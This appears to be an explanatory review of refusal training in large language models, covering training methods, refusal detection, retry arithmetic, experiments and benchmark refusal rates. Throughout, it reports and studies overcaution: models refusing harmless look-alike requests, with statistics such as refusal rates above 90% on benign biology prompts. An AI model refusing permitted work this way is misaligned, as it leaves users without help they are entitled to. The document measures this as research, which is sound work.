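# How refusal training changes what AI systems decline, how visibly they decline it, and how users respond

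## What refusal training is and what a count of refusals measures

Refusal training is any training that makes an AI model more likely to decline a category of request. A category is a group of requests that a developer's policy treats alike, such as requests about weapons, self-harm or a political topic. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse to keep dangerous instructions from spreading, to protect vulnerable users, and for legal and reputational reasons. After a refusal, some users drop the subject, while others complain or rephrase the request and try again. A developer who trains a model to decline more may therefore record more refusals both because the model declines a larger share of requests and because users make more requests.

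### How a model learns to refuse

A pretrained model has learned to continue text but has no settled habit of declining requests. The simplest way to teach it to decline a category of requests is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests from the category, pair each with a written refusal, and adjust the model's weights until a refusal becomes the more probable continuation of such a request. They usually mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to decline any request with a certain surface feature, such as the word "kill". The make-up of the examples matters a good deal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of refusals in biology, cites an earlier audit of training datasets in which the mix of refusal types correlated strongly with how deployed models behave.

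In preference training, the model produces two or more replies to one request, a human rater or another model picks the better one, and training makes replies like it more likely. Suppose raters prefer a refusal when someone asks for a nerve-agent recipe and an answer when someone asks how nerve agents affect the body. The model gradually learns a boundary between the two requests. Nobody has to write that boundary down, which makes the method flexible but hard to inspect. A slight preference for caution among the raters can become a general tendency to refuse.

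In training on a written policy, the developer drafts rules that set the boundary for each category. A model uses these rules to grade draft replies or to criticise and rewrite them, and the grades and rewritten replies become training data. Some developers also train the model to reason through the relevant rule before it replies. The policy can set a target other than a plain refusal. Safe-completion training, for example, aims for the most helpful reply that stays within the rules.

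Developers often combine these methods, all of which change the model's weights. None produces a list of forbidden requests that anyone could look up, so outsiders rely mainly on testing the model to find the limits of a category it was trained to refuse.

### Filters and fallback

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or replies and can block or reroute them. It doesn't change the chat model's weights, but its effect can look almost identical to that of training. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on Tulu-2, an open chat model, using 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all worded like jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions). Without extra protection, the model complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. After safety fine-tuning, it complied with 2.3% of the harmful prompts and refused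 1.2% of the harmless ones. The researchers then added their own classifier, WildGuard, to the model without this fine-tuning and replaced any flagged exchange with a stock refusal. This system complied with 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.4% of the harmless ones. A user of either system would have seen a refusal without being told which mechanism had produced it.

Model fallback is even harder to spot. The product sends a flagged request to a different model, usually a less capable or more cautious one. That model may answer in full, hedge, or refuse because of its own training. Unless the product displays a notice, the user sees only a reply, which may be worse than usual.

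Programmers who reach a model through its API, the interface for software, get more information about refusals. *JudgeSense* (2026) lists the codes that Anthropic, Google and services that follow OpenAI's format use to mark a declined request, typically alongside an empty reply. Researchers disagree about whether to count such blocks as refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and left the 2% of requests that a safety filter blocked out of their analysis of refusals. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) counted error codes as refusals. They had little choice, because GPT-5 declined partly in sentences and partly through error codes, while the older GPT-4.1 used only sentences.

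Researchers sometimes infer the mechanism behind refusals from the pattern of replies. Weidener's team found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models fell under a single reason, safety policy. Changing the general instructions given to the models moved the Anthropic refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models in that check. The team took this as a sign that the refusals come from the access path, not the model's weights. This is plausible but unproven, because fine-tuning on a handful of template refusals could also produce uniform behaviour. A refusal count for a released product therefore describes the whole system, and isolating the effect of refusal training requires an experiment that compares a model before and after that training.

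### Refusal rate and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that the model declines, so it means very little without the set. Li's team found that 77% of replies to their harmful prompts did not comply. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues and measured average refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%. On the 141 protein-design prompts of *RefusalBench*, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

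Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Rao's team give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process and gets a reply about acts of violence. Measuring it takes a second denominator, as in Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*:

- refusal rate = refused harmful prompts ÷ all harmful prompts
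- over-refusal rate = refused harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts

A refusal rate pooled across risky and benign prompts doesn't show how well a model separates the two. In *RefusalBench*, Grok 4.20 separated them best but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

Some refusals have no evident connection with a policy on the topic. In the first run of the Wikipedia test, GPT-4.1 attributed 103 of its 166 refusals to the length of the passage. Dai's team later began cutting such passages to 19,000 characters and asking again. The models then repeated some of them but still declined others, again citing length, although they had repeated longer passages elsewhere. The team counted the passages that were still declined as refusals and doubted that length was the real reason.

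### How researchers detect a refusal

Phrase matching is the method that takes the fewest resources. A program searches each reply for words or phrases typical of refusals and counts the reply as a refusal if it finds even one. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious fine-tuning, uses a list of six, including "sorry", "cannot" and "it's important to". A bread recipe containing the words "it's important to rest the dough" would therefore count as a refusal.

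A phrase list can distort a refusal count more by missing refusals than by flagging replies that aren't refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, checked a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those in indirect language, and raised few false alarms. Counting with the list would have given a refusal rate of about 28.5%, compared with 47% from the human labels. GPT-4o, judging the same replies, agreed with the human labels 94.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the list.

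Lists of refusal phrases also go out of date. Dai's team wrote a separate list for each model by reading its first batch of replies, and each list caught every refusal in that batch. If a later version of the model words its refusals differently, the same list will miss them, and the count will fall even if the model refuses just as often.

A trained classifier learns the distinction from labelled examples. Rao's team built WildGuard by fine-tuning a small open model on 86,759 items to label whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Harm and refusal need separate labels because a harmless reply to the Python question might be either an answer or an over-refusal. On the team's human-labelled test set, WildGuard had an F1 score of 88.6 for refusal detection, compared with 66.3 for a phrase list and 92.4 for GPT-4. F1 penalises both missed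 refusals and false alarms, and its maximum is 100. These results are from 2024, but researchers still use the classifier.

Many recent studies use a general-purpose model to judge whether a reply is a refusal, giving it the request, the reply and a written instruction. Such judges agree well with one another about refusals. In the pilot data of *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.95 on refusal; kappa corrects agreement for chance, and 1 is perfect. On whether a reply was unsafe, their kappa was only 0.47 for one model's replies and 0.21 for another's. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers who checked the judge agreed with it closely in most of the Indic languages tested (0.85 to 0.91), but only at 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused most of the disagreements. Judges can also refuse to classify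 a reply, as happened with 0.5% of replies in the study by Li and colleagues. High agreement between two judges shows that they apply an instruction in the same way, but not that the instruction defines refusal sensibly.

### Where the detectors part ways

Partial answers are hard to label as refusals or non-refusals. Three members of Joad's team labelled replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless look-alikes, and they disagreed about roughly 11% of the replies. In one disputed reply, to a question about getting rid of bed bugs, the model said that as an AI it could not give specific pest-control advice, then offered general information. Where the three readers agreed, the classifier WildGuard matched them on 96.3% of replies and phrase matching on 90.0%. Over the full set, WildGuard's agreement with the majority label fell to 89.5%. Joad and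 colleagues attribute the drop to ambiguous replies rather than systematic errors in the classifier, which seems right because the human readers also disagreed about those replies.

An explicit refusal is a reply that states that the model will not or cannot do what the user asked. Partial compliance is a reply that gives general information but leaves out the actionable part, without stating that the model is declining. Published rules differ in how they classify these and similar replies. WildGuard's annotation guide counts direct refusals, redirections away from the request, and replies that do one part of a task while declining another. It excludes answers with a disclaimer and replies that first refuse and then deliver. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any reply with a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not help, so it includes replies that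 refuse and then deliver. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classifies replies by whether they contain the actionable content. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a middle class, "partial refusal", for replies that comply but add a disclaimer or ethical remarks.

| Reply | Treated as a refusal in | Treated otherwise in |
|---|---|---|
| Says it cannot help, then delivers the content | *Which Words a Model Fears* | Rao and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
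| Delivers the content with a warning | *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (as partial refusal) | Rao and colleagues; *Which Words a Model Fears*; *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* |
| Stays on topic, silently omits the actionable part | *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | *Which Words a Model Fears*; Weidener and colleagues (as partial compliance) |
| Does one part, openly declines another | Rao and colleagues; *Which Words a Model Fears* | Li and colleagues (as partial compliance) |

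A study's result can depend on its rule for counting refusals. In *RefusalBench*, nine of 18 frontier models tended to hedge but help on the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no count cannot show. Suppose a developer retrains a model to give partial answers where it used to refuse flatly, but the model still withholds the same actionable content. The measured refusal rate would collapse if a study counted open statements of refusal, but would not change if it counted replies without actionable content. Reporting two rates avoids some of this problem. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), a study of replies to people disclosing suicidal thoughts, gives one rate for explicit refusal and another for any refusal, which also includes replies that only refer the person elsewhere and generic replies that do not engage.

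### Attempts, refusals and noticed refusals

An attempt is one request in the category sent by a user, whether or not the model answers it. Two identities then connect what a model does with what users experience:

- refusals = attempts × refusal rate
- noticed refusals = attempts × refusal rate × share that users recognise as refusals

Refusals that users notice add to salience, which is how much users and the public notice and talk about a refused category. A count of noticed refusals can still be a poor measure of salience, since one widely shared screenshot may raise it more than thousands of refusals that people notice but dismiss. Over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that resemble the refused category, need to be counted separately. These requests fall outside the category as the policy defines it, but users may well attribute the refusals to the category.

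Refusal training directly changes the refusal rate. It can also change how refusals are worded, and therefore the share that users recognise. It affects users' attempts only through their reactions to refusals. The simplest reaction is a retry, in which the user sends the refused request again, unchanged or reworded.

An invented example shows how much retries alone can do. Users send 1,000 initial requests, the model refuses each with probability p, and a user who meets a refusal retries with probability 0.5. The first round produces 1,000p refusals and therefore 500p retries. Each later round is 0.5p times the size of the one before, so the rounds sum to

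attempts = 1,000 / (1 − 0.5p)

At p = 0.1 this gives about 1,053 attempts and 105 refusals, and at p = 0.8 about 1,667 attempts and 1,333 refusals. The refusal rate has risen eightfold and the number of refusals almost thirteenfold. The extra 614 attempts all come from the same people asking again, but someone who looked only at the number of attempts might conclude that the restriction had increased interest in the topic.

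The formula assumes that the refusal probability, p, is the same for every retry. Rewording a request may lower it, and a filter that blocks a fixed phrase may keep it near 1 when a user repeats the request word for word. If the refusal probability in the example is 0.8 for first requests and 0.4 for retries, there are 1,500 attempts and 1,000 refusals. The refusal rate over all attempts is then 67%, although the model refuses 80% of first requests. The constant retry probability of 0.5 is also a simplification, because people get tired of retrying, and a user who does not recognise a partial answer as a refusal has less reason to try again.

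The number of refusals users notice also depends on how visibly the model declines. Users would notice about 1,200 of the 1,333 refusals if they recognised 90% of them, but only about 400 if the model declined so quietly that they recognised 30%.

Training experiments and tests of released models provide evidence about the refusal rate. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past a model's limits, shows how that rate changes over repeated attempts. Analyses of refusal wording and user studies provide evidence about the share of refusals that people recognise. Conversation logs are the closest evidence on attempts and retries, and studies of website warnings and blocks offer a more distant analogy. Cases from deployed products provide evidence mostly about salience.

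## Training experiments on teaching a model to refuse a category

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion. They wanted it to keep answering factual questions about politics. After training, the model refused 84.75% of the 6,000 test requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 9.47% before.

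Although every request in the training data was political, the average share of unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Over-refusal also increased. Of the 250 prompts in XSTest that look harmful but are harmless, the model refused 5 (2%) before training and 185 (74%) afterwards.

None of the experiments in this section involved users. The researchers sent fixed lists of prompts, so the number of attempts stayed the same and any change in the number of refusals came from the model.

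The political result comes from an extreme training set, which contained no answered requests. López-Ávila's team instructed the model to refuse each of about 40,000 harmful political prompts, used the classifier WildGuard to check that it had, and then trained the model to give those refusals without the instruction. When the model did not refuse at first, they retried with firmer instructions, which cut the share of prompts without a usable refusal from 19.88% to 0.20%. The team measured the political result in a single run, after four of its twelve passes through the data, and gives no confidence intervals. When they repeated some other runs with a different random seed, over-refusal on XSTest differed by at most 8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 72 points, but the exact figure of 74% deserves little weight.

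The fall in unsafe replies is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something general about harm from the political examples or may have become reluctant to answer anything that looks risky. A model that refuses three quarters of harmless look-alikes would do well on tests of harmful requests either way, and López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. They also cite published results for ThinkSafe, the method they built on, which trains the same model on many kinds of harmful request. Its unsafe rates on the three tests were 0.32% to 9.14%, with over-refusal of only 1.2%.

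### Why refusals spread to similar requests

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that refusal training can make models refuse harmless requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added harmful prompts paired with refusals to the ordinary training examples of open models. A share of about 5% was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused some harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues used the same method on three newer models, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two models gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest did so for 72%. All three refused between 21% and 34% of the XSTest prompts that resemble harmful requests but are harmless.

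Lu's team explain the spread through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions for others. Let x be a harmful prompt in the training data, y the refusal paired with it, and x′ some other prompt. One small training step on x changes the probability π that the model refuses x′ by approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. G is the gap between the model's current prediction on the training example and the refusal it should give. K measures how much the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability.

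Suppose a model is trained to refuse a prompt asking how to kill a person, and the training data doesn't include a question about how to kill a Python process. At first the model tends to answer both. Its error on the harmful prompt is therefore large, and training changes the weights that affect the start of the reply, making a refusal more probable. Many of those weights also affect the reply to the Python question, so a refusal becomes more probable there too. The effect is smaller for a question about hurricanes, which has less in common with the harmful prompt. After many training steps, a refusal may become the most probable reply to the Python question.

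The size of the effect depends on K, the measure of similarity between prompts, which Lu's team scaled so that a prompt's similarity to itself is 1. If K for the two "kill" prompts were 0.8 (an invented figure), training on the harmful one would shift the model's response to the harmless one very roughly 80% as far as training directly on the harmless one would, other things being equal. The team estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts, and found that it was particularly high between harmful prompts and look-alikes. They analysed only the first token (word or word fragment) of the reply, because the start of a reply largely determines whether it becomes a refusal. They had to approximate K from a subset of the model's weights.

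### How refusal rates move during training

As Lu's team trained their models, the models refused more harmful prompts and, at the same time, more harmless prompts that resembled them. A model can also become more likely to refuse before it refuses anything. When asked how hurricanes form, the smallest model still answered, but the total probability it gave to a list of stock refusals reached about 10%. In the two larger models, this probability changed only slightly for the same question.

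In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) measured how often five models that can use Arabic refused 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, at successive stages of training. When they trained the models on refusals alone, with 32 examples per step, three refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts within 10 steps (about 320 examples), and the other two did so within 30 (about 960).

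Training on a mix of 70% answered harmless requests and 30% refusals prevented this collapse. The table shows refusal rates on harmless and harmful prompts during that training.

| Model | Before training (harmless / harmful) | Step 50 | Middle checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4% / 86.2% | 39.9% / 98.2% | 25.2% / 93.7% | 19.5% / 92.4% |
| Fanar | 28.8% / 74.7% | 13.2% / 86.5% | 19.5% / 92.0% | 13.1% / 88.3% |
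| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 35.1% / 96.7% | 42.4% / 97.4% | 37.1% / 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 24.6% / 93.0% | 36.0% / 95.5% | 35.6% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 26.1% / 95.3% | 39.8% / 97.7% | 32.6% / 96.7% |

The two rates move in the same direction in 13 of the 15 intervals, as the account by Lu and colleagues would predict. One exception is tiny, and the other is the first interval for Fanar, which began with the highest over-refusal rate of the five models and learned to refuse fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones. Refusal training can therefore reduce over-refusal when the model starts too cautious and the data include enough answers.

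Refusals can also fail to spread where developers would want them to. Zbib's team tested the best version of each model on harmful requests in Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. Training had raised the refusal rate on these requests only from 30.0% to 43.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70.0% to 74.8% for ALLaM, while both models refused about 92% of the harmful prompts in the main test. Low similarity between the two ways of writing would explain the gap, but the team did not measure that similarity. Their automatic judge was less reliable on Arabizi, where it matched the human labels for 77.5% of replies.

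### Whether the category becomes more distinct inside the model

Ordinary refusal training seems to do little to make a model represent the refused category more distinctly. In the experiment by Lu's team, the similarity between the model's representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes stayed high and roughly constant throughout training. The model learned to refuse the harmful prompts without learning to tell them apart from the look-alikes. After training, the researchers also had an algorithm sort the XSTest prompts into two groups by the model's internal activity. At best, the groups matched the harmful and harmless labels for less than 76% of the prompts.

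Zbib and colleagues, among others, have found internal signals related to refusal that separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well. Such a signal may exist before refusal training, so finding one afterward does not show that the training made the category more distinct.

Lu's team then tested whether the similarity causes refusals to spread to harmless prompts. Before the refusal training, they added a short stage that taught no refusals but separated the model's internal representations of 500 harmful prompts from those of 250 harmless look-alikes. The same refusal training as before then produced far fewer refusals of harmless prompts. The look-alikes came from XSTest, so a fairer test is OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

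| Model | Safe replies to harmful prompts, without → with the extra stage | Over-refusal on OR-Bench, without → with the extra stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 28% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 41% → 15% |

This is good evidence that similarity inside the model contributes to over-refusal, because the researchers changed the similarity and over-refusal fell. However, the extra stage lowered the quality of the two larger models' replies. A judge model rated them better than the ordinary refusal-trained model's replies in only about 46% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

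### Answered examples limit the spread

Developers usually mix answered requests into the training data. These also counter the spread of refusals, because each makes an answer more likely for similar prompts. Zbib's team tried several mixtures and, for each model, selected the one with the lowest over-refusal among those that refused about 90% of harmful prompts. For four of the models, this mixture contained only 5% refusals. The selected versions refused 14.0% to 22.6% of harmless prompts. ALLaM and Fanar refused fewer than before training, but the Llama model and both Qwen models refused at least twice as many.

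Training with a larger share of refusals added little safety. Qwen2.5-7B refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.8% of harmless ones after training on a mixture with 5% refusals. With 30% refusals, it refused 96.0% of harmful prompts and 30.6% of harmless ones. The share of refusals may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not equalise the amount of training across mixtures.

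Which prompts a model is trained to answer matters as much as how many. López-Ávila's team built pairs of political prompts on the same subject, with a harmful one to refuse and a harmless one to answer. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request for an argument that the agency's enforcement was malicious. The team added about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 other pairs. The refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless prompts, but only from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones.

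The improvement was limited to the trained category, though. In a later comparison after twelve passes through the data, examples of this kind cut over-refusal on the harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6% but left it at 13.2% on XSTest. In a second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, over-refusal fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the political prompts but rose slightly on XSTest, from 18.0% to 19.2%. A developer who teaches a model the limits of one category should therefore not expect it to stop refusing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in other categories.

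López-Ávila's team reduced over-refusal on XSTest by writing nearly 12,000 harmless prompts that used alarming words in innocent senses, including idioms, technical terms and political metaphors, and adding them to the training data. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether unsafe replies fell or rose as a result. The source of the answers also seemed to matter. When the team used answers that the model had written itself and a classifier had checked, rather than answers from an existing dataset, over-refusal on XSTest was 5.2% instead of 15.2% in one setting and 4.4% instead of 25.2% in another, but there were slightly more unsafe replies. Both the writer and the checking changed, so it is unclear which of them helped.

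Lu's team had less success with training on answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When they added the 250 such prompts from XSTest, with answers, to their refusal training, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 47% in Qwen2.5-7B, did not change in Llama-3-8B, and rose slightly in the smallest model. They see this as a reason to change the model's representations first. But López-Ávila's team used thousands of these prompts, so the smaller number may explain much of the difference.

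### The wording of training refusals affects their spread

A typical refusal in a training set begins with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples plus 256 to 2,048 harmful prompts, and paired the harmful prompts with the stock sentence alone, the reason alone, or both. The table gives compliance rates on the harmless XSTest prompts after training, so a higher figure means less over-refusal.

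| Model | Stock sentence only, 256 → 2,048 prompts | Sentence and reason, 256 → 2,048 prompts | Reason only, 256 → 2,048 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

The rates look low partly because Kim and Kim count a harmless request as refused if the reply contains any disclaimer, even when the model goes on to answer it. The differences between columns are still large. After training on 256 stock refusals, the Llama model complied with only 3% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test. Adding another 1,792 stock refusals mostly increased over-refusal, since compliance with harmful prompts fell to 1% while compliance with harmless prompts fell by two thirds.

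Training on reasons alone was slightly less safe than training on both parts. With 256 training prompts, the four models complied with 0% to 6% of the harmful prompts in two tests when trained on reasons alone, compared with 0% to 3% when trained on both parts. With a larger training set, one model trained on reasons alone reached 12% on one test. The two kinds of training gave similar results on jailbreak tests. Reasons that named the requested action reduced over-refusal more than generic ones. For the Llama model, compliance on XSTest was 80% with specific reasons and 66% with generic ones.

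The drop in compliance with harmless prompts may come less from the refusing words than from starting every refusal the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the Llama model's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% for an actual refusal sentence. With 15 different refusal sentences in place of the stock ones, compliance was 55%. This fits Lu's team's emphasis on the first token. If every reply to a harmful prompt begins the same way, each training example strengthens that opening, and a harmless prompt with similar wording may trigger it.

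Kim and Kim tested this link to surface features by tying the refusal sentence to a single word. They made five versions of the training data, each with a different chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). Only replies to prompts containing that word began with a refusal sentence, and all other replies gave only reasons. Each resulting model answered fewer harmless questions containing its chosen word. For the Llama model, compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 82% to 76% for "kill", though the drop for "kill" was only three of 50 questions. The effect sometimes spread to other words. In all four Llama versions that targeted a word other than "money", compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42%.

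Models trained only on reasons also decline differently. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help, but did not say it was refusing. Users may be less likely to recognise such a reply as a refusal.

### Preference training can move refusals in either direction

Zbib's team applied direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, to their fine-tuned models. They used 10,000 pairs of replies to harmful prompts, in which the refusal was preferred, and 10,000 pairs of replies to harmless ones, in which the helpful answer was preferred to a refusal. This training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 18.6% to 13.7% on harmless prompts and from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful ones. It raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless prompts and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones. In all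 four models that the team could compare directly, the two rates again rose or fell together.

Preference labels also reflect choices about which replies count as good. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, made these choices explicit by deriving each label from written rules. They ranked replies, from best to worst, as helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. If a user asks for a method on a sensitive topic, the rules class any substantive answer as harmful compliance, regardless of whether it contains dangerous instructions or a safe alternative. After training on 465 pairs labelled this way, a model refused 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts and 40.82% of the OR-Bench look-alikes, averaged over five runs.

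### Safe-completion training

Lyu and Rahmani's rules illustrate a problem with a refuse-or-comply target. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked house. A reply that explains how locks work and recommends a locksmith, but leaves out how to pick the lock, could get the same bottom rank as full instructions. Training would then favour a flat refusal over a useful and probably harmless answer.

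Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described in August 2025, judges the reply instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. One grade, s, measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

The grades in this example are invented and run from 0 to 1. Full instructions for picking the lock might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. The general explanation might score h = 0.6 and s = 0.9, for a reward of 0.54, so training would favour it. Because the reward multiplies the two grades, helpfulness cannot make up for a complete breach of the policy. A refusal can still be the best reply when nothing useful is safe to give, and one that gives a reason and offers an alternative gets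 a higher reward than a bare one.

Safe-completion training suits dual-use requests, where general information is safe but detailed instructions are not. A refuse-or-comply target forces the developer to choose one response or the other for such a request, often by guessing the user's intent. Safe-completion training depends instead on accurate grades. Lyu and Rahmani point out that a language model still judges whether a reply satisfies the rules, and that its judgement is hard to inspect. A grader that misses a dangerous detail would reward the model for including it.

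Yuan's team compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse or comply. They also ran a controlled comparison of the two training methods, which is stronger evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. OpenAI, which was testing its own method, reported that safe-completion training made models more helpful and improved safety, especially on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

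## How often released models decline, by category and over time

Outsiders can test a released model without access to its training. They send it a fixed list of prompts, count the refusals, and repeat the test with other models or on later dates. The first such test sets dealt mainly with over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues trace them from XSTest to OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench. OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, showed that safer models tended to over-refuse more. SORRY-Bench showed that phrasing, dialect and formatting can change refusal rates substantially.

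### Biology prompts at three levels of risk

Weidener's team wrote the prompts for their biology test, RefusalBench, in sets of three that differ only in the target protein of a protein-design task. The benign-tier target is an ordinary human protein. The borderline-tier target comes from an organism that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use-tier target is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds to the target, which is a human cell receptor in the first prompt, a tuberculosis protein in the second, and a bacterial toxin in the third.

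In May 2026 the team sent the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Three other models judged the replies, and a reply counted as a refusal if it openly declined or deflected to a different or narrower task. The average refusal rate across all models was 20.0% in the benign tier, 33.6% in the borderline tier and 41.8% in the dual-use tier. Rates differed greatly between individual models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | Youden's J |
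|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
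| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |

### Youden's J

The last column measures how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones:

J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 85% of harmless ones has a J of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, while one that refuses 50% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones has a J of 0.45. The first model refuses far more often, but its refusals are very weak evidence that a prompt was harmful.

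Kimi K2.6 resembles the first model. It had the highest refusal rate in the test and hardly distinguished between the tiers. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and distinguished between the tiers much better.

J weights both kinds of error equally, which a developer may not want. Grok failed to refuse 18.3% of the dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused them all. If a single dangerous answer could do great damage, the lower J might be worth accepting to avoid one.

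The score also depends on which prompts count as harmful. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research setting, and a molecule that binds to a toxin could be useful in a diagnostic test or an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only expert reviewers could judge whether a given refusal was warranted. They also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of these, and using them as the harmful set raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92. GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 10.7%, which lowers its J from 0.38 to 0.06. The main contrast holds with either set, since Grok still comes first and Kimi stays below 0.1.

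### Refusals vary by task within a category

Refusal rates within biology varied widely by task. When the targets were ordinary human proteins rather than pathogen proteins, the four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 33.9% of those about designing binding molecules and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes.

In the borderline tier, the Anthropic models refused 35.0% of requests for data-analysis scripts and all requests of other kinds. GPT-5.5 showed almost the opposite pattern, refusing 97% of scripting prompts and 57% of structure-prediction prompts across the three tiers. A user who switched developers might therefore be refused less often for one kind of request and more often for another.

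Differences between categories also appear outside laboratory biology. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a hospital room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions in nine categories and counted the replies that violated at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The violation rate averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

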